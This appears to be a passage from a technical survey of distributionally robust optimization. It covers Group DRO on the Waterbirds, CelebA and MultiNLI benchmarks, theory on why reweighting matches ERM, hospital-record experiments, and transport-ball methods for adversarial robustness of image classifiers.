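A trainer who has a group label for every training example does not need to guess a radius. The adversary can reweight whole groups, as in the restricted version that Hu and colleagues proposed, but with no limit on how far the proportions may move. It therefore puts all the weight on the group with the highest average loss, and the learner minimises the loss of whichever group it serves worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) presented the standard algorithm for this method, called Group DRO, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, and tested it partly on a set of bird photographs that they had built to mislead a classifier.

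### Birds on the wrong background

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear in a forest. The backgrounds are swapped for the remaining 5% of each, so only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

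A classifier that uses only the background is right on 95% of the training images and wrong on every bird in an unusual place. Correcting those errors does little to lower the average loss that ERM minimizes, since the 56 waterbirds on land account for 1.2% of it. An ERM model trained in the standard way reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images but only 60.0% on its worst group. The test set contains equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water, which gives enough images to measure the rare groups. The average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training set.

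A divergence ball would be a poor way to protect those 56 images. The adversary would need a chi-squared radius of about 85 to put all its weight on them. With that radius, it could also raise the error rate to 100% for any model that misclassifies more than 1.2% of the images.

Sagawa and colleagues used two more datasets with the same structure. In the CelebA photographs from the previous section, blond hair is rare among men, with only 1,387 examples in the training set. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Because of how crowd workers wrote the sentences, words such as "never" and "nothing" are a sign of contradiction. The smallest of the six groups, pairs whose second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs.

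### The update rule

One could find the worst group at each step and train only on that group, but Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm of this kind was sometimes unstable. Theirs moves weight gradually. Every group has a group weight, and the group weights start equal and always sum to 1. Each training step then

1. measures the average loss of each group under the current model,
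2. multiplies each group's weight by exp(step size × loss),
3. divides all the weights by their total, so that they sum to 1 again, and
4. changes the model's parameters by a gradient step on the weighted sum of the group losses.

Suppose two groups have equal weights of 0.5 and losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and the step size is 0.5. The weights are multiplied by exp(0.1) = 1.105 and exp(0.5) = 1.649, which gives 0.553 and 0.824. Dividing by their total of 1.377 gives new weights of about 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses never changed, the second group would have a weight of 0.69 after two steps and 0.98 after ten.

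After any number of steps, a group's weight is proportional to the exponential of the step size times the group's accumulated loss. The rule is therefore exponential tilting applied to groups, with accumulated loss in place of current loss. In practice, the gradient steps lower the loss of the group with the most weight, and the weights stop changing once all the losses are equal.

On large datasets, the algorithm estimates the losses from small random batches, and a run takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the average of the models from T steps has a worst-group loss that exceeds the best achievable by at most a term of order 1/√T. This bound grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the evidence for them is experimental.

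### Gains that depended on regularisation

The experiments started from pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. With the usual settings and training until the loss stopped falling, Group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA and barely better on MultiNLI. Both methods correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples even in the worst group. When losses are near zero in every group, the adversary has almost no differences in loss on which to base its reweighting, although the model still fails on new members of the rare groups.

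Sagawa and colleagues then used stronger regularisation, meaning any measure that keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. One measure was a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters, with a coefficient of 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA instead of the usual 0.0001. The other was early stopping, after one pass through the images or three through the text. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, for ERM and then Group DRO.

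| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, to convergence | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | no gain |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

A model that cannot fit every training image will get some wrong, and the training method determines which ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the model trained with ERM correctly classified 35.7% of the worst group's training images, compared with 97.5% for the model trained with Group DRO.

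The differences within the lower rows overstate what Group DRO gains, because regularisation made ERM worse on the image datasets. A fairer comparison lets each method use its own best settings, chosen on validation data. Group DRO still raised worst-group accuracy by much more than it lowered average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI, while average accuracy fell by only 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points.

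Much of the gain on images, however, is possible without an adversary. Sagawa and colleagues also trained models on batches that drew equally from every group, which amounts to using fixed weights. On Waterbirds, this gives each of the 56 rare images a sample weight of about 21. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, so Group DRO added only three to six points. On MultiNLI, fixed weights gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, which was lower than ERM's. They seem to have overemphasised a rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO corrects this mistake during training because it adjusts the weights in response to each group's loss.

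Even with strong regularisation, accuracy drops more between training and new data in small groups than in large ones. For the Group DRO model on Waterbirds, the drop was 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to the loss of each group before comparing groups, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, the best value they found, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

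Group DRO needs group labels for training, but they can be inexact. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label for sex with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as smiling, to make 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups. Choosing the method's settings may be harder outside a benchmark. The Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, like the test set. If it were as skewed as the training data, it would have about 14 waterbirds on land, and one error would change that group's accuracy by seven points.

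### Why the weights stop mattering

The theorem mentioned in the previous section, about reweighting in models with more parameters than data points, explains why the two methods tie at 41.1% on CelebA in the table's first row, and what regularisation changes. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai and colleagues consider every method that repeatedly picks weights for the training points and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. These methods include ERM, fixed weights and Group DRO.

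For linear regression the theorem needs four conditions:

- the training inputs are linearly independent,
- the loss is the squared error,
- each point's weight settles down to some positive value, and
- the learning rate is small enough.

All methods that start from the same parameters then end at the same model, although points with tiny weights take longer to fit.

Zhai and colleagues show this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 parameters. ERM, training with fixed weights that balanced the two digits, and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters. The group weights in Group DRO settled, as the theorem requires. Such settling is plausible in general, because the multiplier exp(step size × loss) approaches 1 as the loss approaches zero.

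Regularisation breaks the argument, because the penalised model does not fit every point. Take two training inputs of length 1 at right angles to each other, both with the target value 1, and start the parameters at zero. If an input has weight q (with the two weights summing to 1) and the penalty coefficient is μ, the model's prediction for that input is

q / (q + μ)

Without a penalty, both predictions are exactly 1 for any positive weights. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a penalty of 0.001, they are 0.999 and 0.990, so the weights still hardly matter. Raising the penalty to 0.1 with the same weights gives 0.90 and 0.50, while equal weights would give 0.83 for both. Under a strong penalty, the model fits heavily weighted data more closely than lightly weighted data, which is why the penalty hurt ERM so badly on the rare birds and made Group DRO work.

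The penalty has to be large enough to keep the training loss from approaching zero. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a regularised model's average training loss stays below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most a term of order √ε. On the six digits, a penalty of 0.1 did not change the final result, while a penalty of 10 kept the training loss above zero and led the three methods to different models.

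The regression result requires further assumptions for neural networks. The network must be fully connected and very wide, with a smooth activation function and final-layer connection weights that start at zero. The gap between a reweighted network and an ERM network then shrinks towards zero as the width grows.

Classification is harder to analyse because the logistic loss never reaches zero, so the parameters of an unregularised model grow forever. A linear model's classifications depend only on the direction of its parameters. Under any sample weights that settle at positive values, this direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest training points as far as possible from its decision boundary. For neural networks, the proof requires a regularisation penalty and shows that a network with a very small training loss agrees with a certain max-margin classifier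 on inputs that this classifier decides by a wide enough margin. The required margin shrinks slowly, by only about a third when the training loss falls from 0.01 to 0.0001.

None of these theorems strictly covers Sagawa and colleagues' image classifiers, because ResNet-50 is not a very wide fully connected network and training stops after a finite number of steps. On Waterbirds with the usual settings, both methods fitted every training image, yet Group DRO scored 76.9% on the worst group and ERM scored 60.0%. This 17-point gap suggests that the path of training can matter in real networks even when the final training accuracy is identical, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly.

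If the end point of training depends on the data and the starting parameters but not on the sample weights, one can try more data, better pretraining or a different loss. Zhai and colleagues mention losses that require a larger margin for smaller groups, and losses that fall off more slowly for correct answers, so that the sample weights affect the final direction of a linear classifier. In his 2025 thesis, *Contextures*, Zhai still holds that reweighting samples usually does not work as expected.

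### Hospital records

Waterbirds contains a false clue by design. In most applications, nobody knows whether the data contain one. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested Group DRO and alternative methods on hospital records, where the groups were six age bands, two sexes and five categories of race and ethnicity.

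The largest dataset, from the STARR database, covered 212,140 hospital patients. The models predicted at admission whether a patient would die in hospital, stay for at least seven days, or return within 30 days. Two intensive-care databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, added 21,139 and 30,680 patients, for whom the models predicted death in hospital.

The baseline was ERM on all patients together, with training stopped once the average loss on held-out patients no longer improved. Pfohl and colleagues compared it with

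- a separate model for each group,
- batches with equal numbers from each group,
- ERM with the stopping point and settings chosen for the worst group, and
- five forms of DRO, including Sagawa and colleagues' original rule and versions that adjust for group size.

They judged each model by its average loss, its calibration error (how far predicted risks are from observed rates) and its AUC. For predictions of death, the AUC is the chance that the model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died than for a random patient who survived. They measured all three overall, for each group and for the worst group, and computed confidence intervals by resampling the test patients 1,000 times.

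ERM left room for improvement because its performance varied between groups. For deaths in the STARR data, its AUC was 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men, and 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 44 but 0.73 for both the youngest and the oldest. With few exceptions, none of the alternatives beat it on any measure. DRO's only gain on this task was to reduce calibration error for the oldest patients by 0.0037. Balanced batches reduced calibration error for Black patients by 0.0035, from 0.0065. Choosing settings by the worst group's AUC raised the overall AUC by about 0.007 but worsened overall calibration. With so many groups, measures and methods, a few isolated gains could easily be due to chance. No method improved the predictions of readmission, and on the intensive-care data ERM was best overall, for the worst group and for each group.

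When the groups were age bands, DRO raised losses and lowered AUCs, especially for younger patients, probably because losses are not comparable between ages. In the STARR data, 4.1% of patients aged 75 and over died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44. A model that predicted each group's death rate for everyone in it would have an average logistic loss of 0.17 on the older group and 0.04 on the younger. The adversary therefore keeps its weight on the oldest patients, whose outcomes are the hardest to predict, even if the model cannot do any better for them. One of the five versions of DRO subtracts an estimate of each group's unavoidable loss before comparing groups. It harmed the younger patients' results the least, but it did not beat ERM either.

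Perfect fitting of the training data probably does not explain these failures, since all the methods stopped training early. The results of the separate models suggest another explanation. If the shared model had been giving up accuracy on men to do better on women, a model trained only on men should have beaten it on men. It did not, even though it had plenty of data, from more than 91,000 men. Group DRO can move errors from one group to another, but this helps little if the groups do not need different models. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that better predictions for a group may require more patients from it, or less noise in the prediction problem.

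### When fixed weights are enough

Balanced batches worked well on the bird and face photographs, so the adversary may not be needed. It might be enough to find the right fixed weights and then train as usual. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, work out when this is possible.

At a solution of the Group DRO problem, no small change to the parameters can reduce every group's loss at once, because such a change would also reduce the largest loss. If the losses are differentiable, then some weighted average of the groups' gradients is zero. If the groups are mixed into a single training set using those weights, the DRO solution is a stationary point of ordinary training on the mixture. Słowik and Bottou extend this to infinitely many distributions under a condition that always holds if the data lie in a bounded region, as pixel values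 do.

With a convex loss, the DRO solution is therefore also a solution of ERM on a fixed reweighted dataset, as Sagawa and colleagues had also proved. Without convexity it may not be. Słowik and Bottou give an example with a single parameter w, in which the two groups have losses

tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w)

plus a tiny multiple of w² (these losses can be negative, which does not affect the argument). The worst-group loss is smallest at w = 0, where both losses are 0.76. By symmetry, only an equal mixture has zero slope there. But the average of the two losses is at a peak at w = 0, and by w = 2 it has fallen to about 0.12, with one group at 0.995 and the other at −0.76. Ordinary training on the mixture would slide down one side or the other and abandon a group. No fixed weights lead to the DRO solution.

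Słowik and Bottou expect this problem to be rare in large networks, where the loss surface along the training path tends to be flat or curved upwards, though they say this needs more evidence. They also cite an unpublished 2021 report by David Lopez-Paz, in which simple rebalancing improved performance on the worst group as much as regularised Group DRO did.

Even when suitable weights exist, the trainer does not know them in advance, because they depend on the losses at the solution. Finding them is therefore as hard as solving the DRO problem. Weighting groups by the inverse of their size is a guess at these weights, and it worked poorly on MultiNLI.

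The weights also depend on how one compares the groups. Słowik and Bottou let the trainer subtract a constant from each group's loss before taking the worst, as Pfohl and colleagues did for the unpredictable part of the outcome. Without such constants, a group of photographs from a bad camera could take all the weight, and the model would get much worse on the other groups for a small gain on blurry images. Słowik and Bottou also prove that any model found by ordinary training on a mixture of the groups is a local solution of the DRO problem if each group's constant is set to its loss under that model. Someone can therefore defend almost any compromise between groups as robust by picking suitable constants.

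They advise first training a separate model on each group to find the lowest loss that group can reach. If these losses are not acceptable, DRO will not help, and the trainer should find out what is wrong with the data or the model. If they are acceptable, they can serve as the constants, and group DRO then searches for one model that does almost as well on every group as a model trained only on that group.

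### Shifts inside the minority group

Group DRO protects against changes in the size of the groups, but it assumes that the training examples from each group are typical of it, which is a strong assumption for a group of 56 photographs. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested this assumption by changing the smallest group between training and testing. On Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test. On CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training and all wore glasses in the test. On a set of coloured digits, they rotated the rare group's test images by 90 degrees.

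Reweighting cannot represent examples that the sample lacks, so Jo and colleagues let the adversary move each example a short distance within its group as well as reweight the groups. This combines Group DRO with a transport ball. They measure the distance in the network's last hidden layer, where nearby points should represent similar images. The maximum distance is a constant divided by the square root of the group's size, so a waterbird on land can move about eight times as far as a landbird on land.

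Each training step first moves the example's hidden representation in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls it back if it has gone too far. The algorithm then updates the group weights and the model as in Group DRO, using the loss at the moved point. Some moved points may not correspond to any possible image, so the method guards against somewhat more than the stated worst case. Jo and colleagues argue that the excess is negligible in practice but do not prove it.

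They compared their method with Group DRO and three other methods that use group labels. LISA trains on blends of images, DFR retrains only the last layer on a balanced subsample, and PDE starts with a balanced subset and adds the other data in stages. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, first on the original data and then with the shift.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits |
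|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 / 91.7 | 89.3 / 59.8 | 73.1 / 65.9 |
| LISA | 89.2 / 79.1 | 89.3 / 60.6 | 73.3 / 42.9 |
| DFR | 90.2 / 89.2 | 80.7 / 50.3 | 59.8 / 28.0 |
| PDE | 90.3 / 84.4 | 91.0 / 56.3 | 72.6 / 65.3 |
| Jo and colleagues | 90.8 / 93.7 | 90.4 / 72.1 | 73.6 / 71.8 |

On CelebA, every earlier method lost about 30 points or more. PDE, which had been the best on the original data, lost nearly 35, while the new method lost 18. Part of the drop may occur because blond men with glasses are harder to classify, regardless of the training data. The comparison does not include a model trained on such men, which would show how large that part is. The results on the digits are uncertain because Group DRO and PDE varied by 8 and 11 points over only three runs.

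Group DRO did slightly better on Waterbirds after the shift than before it. Jo and colleagues attribute this to a known fault in the dataset: three species of landbird are labelled "waterbird". After they corrected the labels, Group DRO scored 94.1% on the original data, so the shift to seabirds lowered its score by 2.4 points, a small drop compared with the one on CelebA. Group DRO's reliability on a tiny group seems to depend heavily on which of the group's features are missing from the training sample.

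*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin, 2026) reports better results than Group DRO on several text datasets, including the CivilComments collection of online comments. Its method combines classifiers that are already trained. Instead of choosing a radius, the user sets a target for the average loss, and the method looks for the combination whose loss rises least above that target per nat of KL divergence as the data shift. However, the adversary in the paper's analysis can change only how common each label is. It always gives waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water the same weight, so the guarantee would not cover the problem that Waterbirds was built to study.

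## Moving data points instead of reweighting them

Reweighting a sample cannot add inputs that the sample lacks, so it can fail to represent even a slight change in the data. Suppose a laboratory instrument gives readings of 4.0, 5.0 and 6.0 for three patients, and a second hospital's instrument, which reads 0.1 higher, gives 4.1, 5.1 and 6.1. The two samples have no value in common, so a divergence ball around the first never contains the second, however large its radius. A transport ball can contain the second sample because its adversary moves data points.

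### The cost of a move

The analyst first chooses a cost c(z, z′) for moving a data point from z to z′, with no charge if the point stays where it is. A transport plan specifies how much of each point goes to each destination, and it may split a point between several. The distance between the sample P and another distribution Q is the average cost of the cheapest plan that turns one into the other:

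W(P, Q) = smallest value over transport plans of E[c(z, z′)]

If the cost is ordinary distance, W is the Wasserstein distance, which is 0.1 for the two instruments. If the cost is squared distance, the square root of W is the 2-Wasserstein distance. A transport ball contains every distribution the adversary can reach at an average cost of at most ρ.

Changes in proportions also have a transport cost. In the earlier hospital example, the share of patients over 75 rises from 20% to 40%, so a fifth of all patients must move from the younger group to the older. If the younger patients average 55 and the older ones 80, the minimum transport cost is 0.2 × 25 = 5 years per patient. At the same transport cost, the adversary could instead make every patient five years older or, unless the analyst rules out impossible ages, make one patient in a hundred 500 years older.

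### Where each point goes

As with divergence balls, one can replace the budget with a price λ per unit of cost. The best destination for a point then depends only on that point and on λ: it is wherever the loss minus λ times the moving cost is greatest. The dual problem is

worst case = smallest value over λ ≥ 0 of λρ + E[largest value over z′ of ℓ(z′) − λc(z, z′)]

The right-hand side is never lower than the worst-case average loss. Under any allowed plan, the average loss at the destinations equals the average of ℓ(z′) − λc(z, z′) plus λ times the average moving cost. The first part cannot exceed the expectation in the formula, and the second cannot exceed λρ. Kuhn and colleagues cite proofs that the lowest of these bounds over λ equals the worst case in very general settings.

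Suppose the loss is 2x and the adversary can move the points by an average distance of at most 0.1. Moving a point up by d adds 2d to its loss and incurs a penalty of λd. If λ is below 2, the net gain grows without limit as d increases, so the bound is infinite. If λ is 2 or more, no move gives a net gain, and the bound is the ordinary mean loss plus 0.1λ. This is lowest at λ = 2, so the worst-case mean loss is 0.2 above the ordinary one. The adversary can reach it by raising every point by 0.1, or a tenth of the points by 1.

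Squared distance removes this freedom. The best move at penalty λ is 1/λ for every point, and with a budget of 0.01 the bound is lowest at λ = 10. The mean again rises by 0.2, but only if every point moves by exactly 0.1.

Hu and colleagues proved that worst-case error over a divergence ball ranks classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error rates. This result does not hold for a transport ball. Suppose two classifiers each err on 20% of the data, and their correctly classified points lie 0.5 from the decision boundary for the first classifier and 1 for the second. With an average budget of 0.1, the adversary can push 20% of the data across the first boundary but only 10% across the second, so the worst-case error rates are 40% and 30%.

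### From a moving budget to a penalty on slopes

The linear example generalises. If the loss never rises faster than L per unit of distance, a move of length d adds at most Ld to it, so the worst case is at most

ordinary mean loss + ρL

DRO over a transport ball therefore resembles ordinary training with a penalty on the steepest slope of the loss, whereas with a divergence ball the penalty was on the variance. Kuhn and colleagues report that the bound is exact for many linear models, including logistic regression, for which a 2015 paper first showed it.

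In logistic regression with fixed labels, the steepest slope of the loss is the length of the coefficient vector, so training against a transport ball of radius ρ adds ρ times that length to the average loss. Statisticians had long penalised large coefficients to prevent overfitting. With the transport ball, they can interpret the strength of the penalty as the average distance that the data may move. The form of the penalty depends on how the analyst measures distance. If distance is the largest change in any single feature, the penalty becomes the sum of the absolute coefficients, which tends to set some of them to zero.

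The adversary behind this penalty raises the loss most by moving a few points very far. For example, suppose a model has one feature with a coefficient of 3, and every data point lies on the decision boundary, where the logistic loss is 0.693. Moving all the points by 0.1 in the harmful direction raises the average loss by 0.161. For the same average distance, moving 1% of them by 10 raises it by 0.293, and moving 0.1% of them by 100 raises it by 0.299. The increase approaches the full penalty of 0.3 as the adversary moves fewer points further. If the features have a limited range, as pixels do, the penalty overstates how much the adversary can raise the loss.

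Kuhn and colleagues also describe a result from finance that an investor who guards against all distributions in a transport ball around past returns should, as the radius grows, spread the money equally over all available assets. When the portfolio's loss is linear in the returns, this happens because the penalty on the length of the vector of portfolio shares outweighs the data at a large radius, and among shares that sum to 1, equal shares give the shortest vector.

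### Training with a price on movement

For a neural network the steepest slope is hard to compute, and so is the exact worst case over a transport ball. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoid the second problem by fixing the price λ instead of the budget. Their method repeats two steps:

1. take a training example and move it uphill on ℓ(z′) − λc(z, z′) by gradient ascent, with 15 steps in their experiments, and
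2. take an ordinary training step on the model's parameters, using the moved example.

Gradient ascent can get stuck on a minor peak, so the first step is reliable only if the objective has a single peak. Squared distance has a curvature of 2 in every direction, so subtracting λ times the squared distance lowers the objective's curvature by 2λ. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds K, any λ above K/2 leaves the objective with one peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. A large λ corresponds to a small movement budget, so the method is reliable only for modest movements.

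The loss must also be smooth in the input. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, so their loss can have kinks. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst move for such networks is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. They recommend smooth alternatives such as the exponential linear unit (ELU).

A small experiment compared ELU and ReLU units on points in a plane, labelled by their distance from the origin, with 70% in the inner class. An adversary mostly pushes inner points outwards, so a robust boundary should lie further out by the same amount in every direction. The method learned such a boundary with ELU units, but with ReLU units the boundary moved outwards unevenly.

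#### The certificate

The dual also yields a guarantee for the population from which the sample came. With high probability, for every model in the family and every budget ρ at once, the true worst-case loss is at most

λρ + (average over the training data of the largest ℓ(z′) − λc(z, z′)) + an error term of order 1/√n

The bound is tightest when ρ equals the average moving cost that the adversary incurs on the training data under penalty λ. In plots for two-dimensional data and handwritten digits, the certificate stayed above the worst-case loss measured on test data and nearly equaled it when ρ was near that value.

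Those plots leave out the error term, however. It grows with the complexity of the model family, and Sinha and colleagues concede that it can be prohibitively large for deep networks. They note that the dual bound also applies to a set of test examples without any error term, but it then covers only shifts from that test set. Both versions require finding the true maximum of the objective for each point. On the digits, the objective had the curvature needed for this at 98% of the training images, but when the researchers halved the penalty on moving points, it lacked that curvature at more than 10% of them.

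#### Digits and a balancing pole

Sinha and colleagues compared their method on the MNIST digits with ERM and three established forms of adversarial training, which alter each training image by at most a fixed distance to increase the model's loss. All five models classified at least 99% of unaltered test digits correctly. When an attacker altered the test digits, the four adversarially trained models did better than ERM, and the new method made the fewest errors against small attacks. The new method took five to ten times as long to train as ERM, about the same as the other three adversarial methods.

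Under large attacks, however, models trained with a cap on the change to each pixel did better than the new method, especially against attacks with the same kind of cap. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that at large budgets their method is a heuristic like any other.

Another experiment tested shifts that were not built into the cost function. A program learned to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, while the adversary nudged the state that followed each push. The researchers then changed the physics and measured how long this robust program and an ordinarily trained one kept the pole up, to a maximum of 400 steps. Both averaged about 400 on the original task. With a pole twice as heavy, the ordinary program averaged 150 steps and the robust one 334. The averages were 245 and 400 with a pole half as long, and 190 and 399 with gravity five times as strong. These gains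 are large given that the adversary never changed mass or gravity during training, but the task is simple and the only comparison is with ordinary training.

### A cap on every pixel

The established methods in the digit experiment fit the same mathematics with a different cost. Let a move cost nothing as long as no pixel changes by more than ε, and let it cost an infinite amount if any pixel changes by more or if the label changes. The size of the budget then becomes irrelevant. The adversary moves every image to the worst point in its own small box, and the learner minimises

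E[largest loss over images within ε of the original]

*Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2025) describes three widely used methods in these terms. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly moves the image in a direction that increases the loss and returns it to the box whenever it leaves. TRADES trains on the loss for the original image plus a penalty for any difference between the predictions for the original and the moved image. MART uses a similar penalty but makes it larger when the model gives the correct label a low probability. TRADES and MART can be written as DRO by storing two copies of the image in each data point and letting the adversary move only one.

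A cap on how far each point can move gives a weaker adversary than an average budget of the same size, because the adversary can't concentrate its budget on moving a few points far. In the logistic example, a cap of 0.1 raises the average loss by 0.161, just over half of the 0.3 that an average budget allows. For the linear loss 2x, both raise the average loss by 0.2.

The measure of distance matters at least as much. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so changing each of them by 0.1 moves it a straight-line distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. The average digit is only 9.2 from a blank image. A cap on the change to each pixel can therefore look small but allow a very large move by Sinha and colleagues' measure, which probably explains some of their method's weakness against attacks that use such a cap.

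### Moving and reweighting together

A transport ball handles some shifts badly. If two groups of data points lie far apart, moving weight from one to the other uses up a large budget, although a change in their proportions may be the likeliest shift of all. Birrell and Ebrahimi combine the two kinds of adversary by defining a distance with an intermediate stop R:

distance from P to Q = smallest value over R of (divergence of R from P + transport cost from R to Q)

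The adversary first reweights the sample to get R and then moves the points to get Q, and both steps draw on one budget. With the KL divergence for the first step, the dual is

worst case = smallest value over λ > 0 of λρ + λ log E[exp(ℓ*/λ)]

where ℓ* is the largest value of ℓ(z′) − λc(z, z′) for each point. This is the exponential tilting formula with ℓ* in place of the ordinary loss. In computation the moves come first, and the weights follow from the result.

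Suppose a model misclassifies two of ten images and would misclassify two more if the adversary moved them within the pixel cap. These moves alone raise the error rate from 20% to 40%. They use none of the budget, so the adversary can use all of it for reweighting. With ρ = 0.105, it can give each of the four misclassified images a weight of 1.57 and each correctly classified image a weight of 0.62, which raises the weighted error to 63%.

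Some other divergences give no weight to images whose ℓ* is below a threshold, as the chi-squared ball does with ordinary losses. The reweighting takes little extra computation because it adds at most two variables to optimize during training. It carries the same risk with mislabelled images as other forms of DRO.

#### Results on small images

Birrell and Ebrahimi tested their method, ARMOR, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. They also compared it with an earlier method called UDR, which replaces the hard cap on pixel changes with a penalty for exceeding it. The table gives accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack, a strong collection of attacks, first for CIFAR-10 and then for CIFAR-100.

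| Training loss | Hard cap | Soft cap | Hard cap with reweighting | Soft cap with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.5 / 39.3 | 48.4 / 41.9 | – | 48.6 / 43.8 |
| TRADES | 49.1 / 46.7 | 49.9 / 47.8 | 51.8 / 49.9 | – |
| MART | 48.2 / 44.8 | 49.1 / 48.5 | 50.6 / 50.2 | – |

Birrell and Ebrahimi emphasise gains of up to 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100 over the soft-cap methods. Holding the cap fixed better isolates the effect of reweighting. Reweighting added between 2.4 and 5.4 points to TRADES and MART with a hard cap. With PGD and a soft cap, it added 1.9 points on CIFAR-100 but only 0.2 on CIFAR-10, where the soft cap had already added nearly six.

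Despite its gains under attack, ARMOR was 1.4 to 3.6 points less accurate than the matching soft-cap method on unaltered images in five of six comparisons. Ordinary training reached 95.2% and 77.5% on unaltered images, but 0% under attack. Birrell and Ebrahimi took most of the comparison figures from the earlier paper on UDR instead of retraining those models, so differences of a point or less mean little.

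#### Guarantees for a fixed budget

The worst case computed from a sample may differ from the worst case around the population. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) bounds this gap for the soft caps used in practice, which earlier theorems on Wasserstein distances did not cover. The paper keeps the budget fixed as the sample grows.

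For movement alone, they consider the lowest worst-case loss that any model in the family can achieve. The chance that the sample and population values differ, in a given direction, by more than a complexity term plus ε is at most

exp(−2nε²/β²)

where β is an upper limit on the loss. With 50,000 independent examples, losses between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 1 in 22,000. Bad luck in sampling is therefore a minor concern, and the usefulness of the bound depends on the complexity term, which shrinks as n grows under suitable conditions but may be large for a deep network.

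Birrell and Shen prove a similar bound for movement combined with reweighting, but it applies only to classification. It has an extra term for each class, because a sample with too few examples of a class gives little information about the worst case for that class. They also show that a model that minimises the worst-case loss on the sample nearly minimises it on the population. The theorem assumes that training has found such a model, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

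### The cost function decides which shifts count

Everything above depends on the choice of transport cost. For hospital records, a cost that adds up changes in age and blood pressure must set how many years count the same as one unit of pressure, and changing the units changes the adversary. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel makes no difference to a viewer but can change thousands of pixel values. A small ball may exclude that shift while allowing a faint speckle that no camera would produce.

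Sinha and colleagues treat this freedom as an advantage. An analyst can rule out some moves entirely, for example to keep labels fixed or to confine changes to one region of an image, as when an attacker puts a sticker on a road sign. The researchers also criticise the usual pixel cap because at large budgets it allows changes that make a picture unrecognisable to people, while a more realistic attacker might heavily alter a few critical areas. Jo and colleagues addressed this by measuring distance in the network's last hidden layer, but a budget in those units is hard to relate to anything that might happen in the world.

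Adding a divergence, as Birrell and Ebrahimi do, lets the adversary change group sizes without a prohibitive penalty, but it also requires choosing how heavily to penalize reweighting relative to moving points. They tune this ratio as a hyperparameter. If one tunes it for accuracy under a particular attack, the penalty will suit that attack, and there is no reason to expect it to suit a new hospital or camera. The pole-balancing experiment is a hopeful sign that a roughly chosen penalty can still help with other shifts.

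Keeping each label fixed while its data point moves causes another problem. Sinha and colleagues altered a handwritten 8 until their model misread it as a 3, and they judged such mistakes reasonable to the human eye. If the altered digit really looks like a 3, the label 8 is now wrong. A budget large enough to allow such changes therefore penalises a model for reading the digit as a person would.

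## Language models: text domains, preference data and reasoning problems

Most DRO methods for language models reweight text instead of altering it, perhaps because distances between texts are hard to define. For example, adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence's wording but can reverse its meaning.

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text, then adjust it to people's preferences between possible responses, and often go on to train it on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers have tried DRO at each of these stages. A DRO adversary gives more weight to examples with high loss, but training cannot remove all of that loss. Some text is unpredictable, people disagree about which response is better, and some problems are too hard for the model or have a wrong answer key. A useful method has to keep the adversary from putting its weight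 on such examples.

### Choosing the mixture of pretraining text

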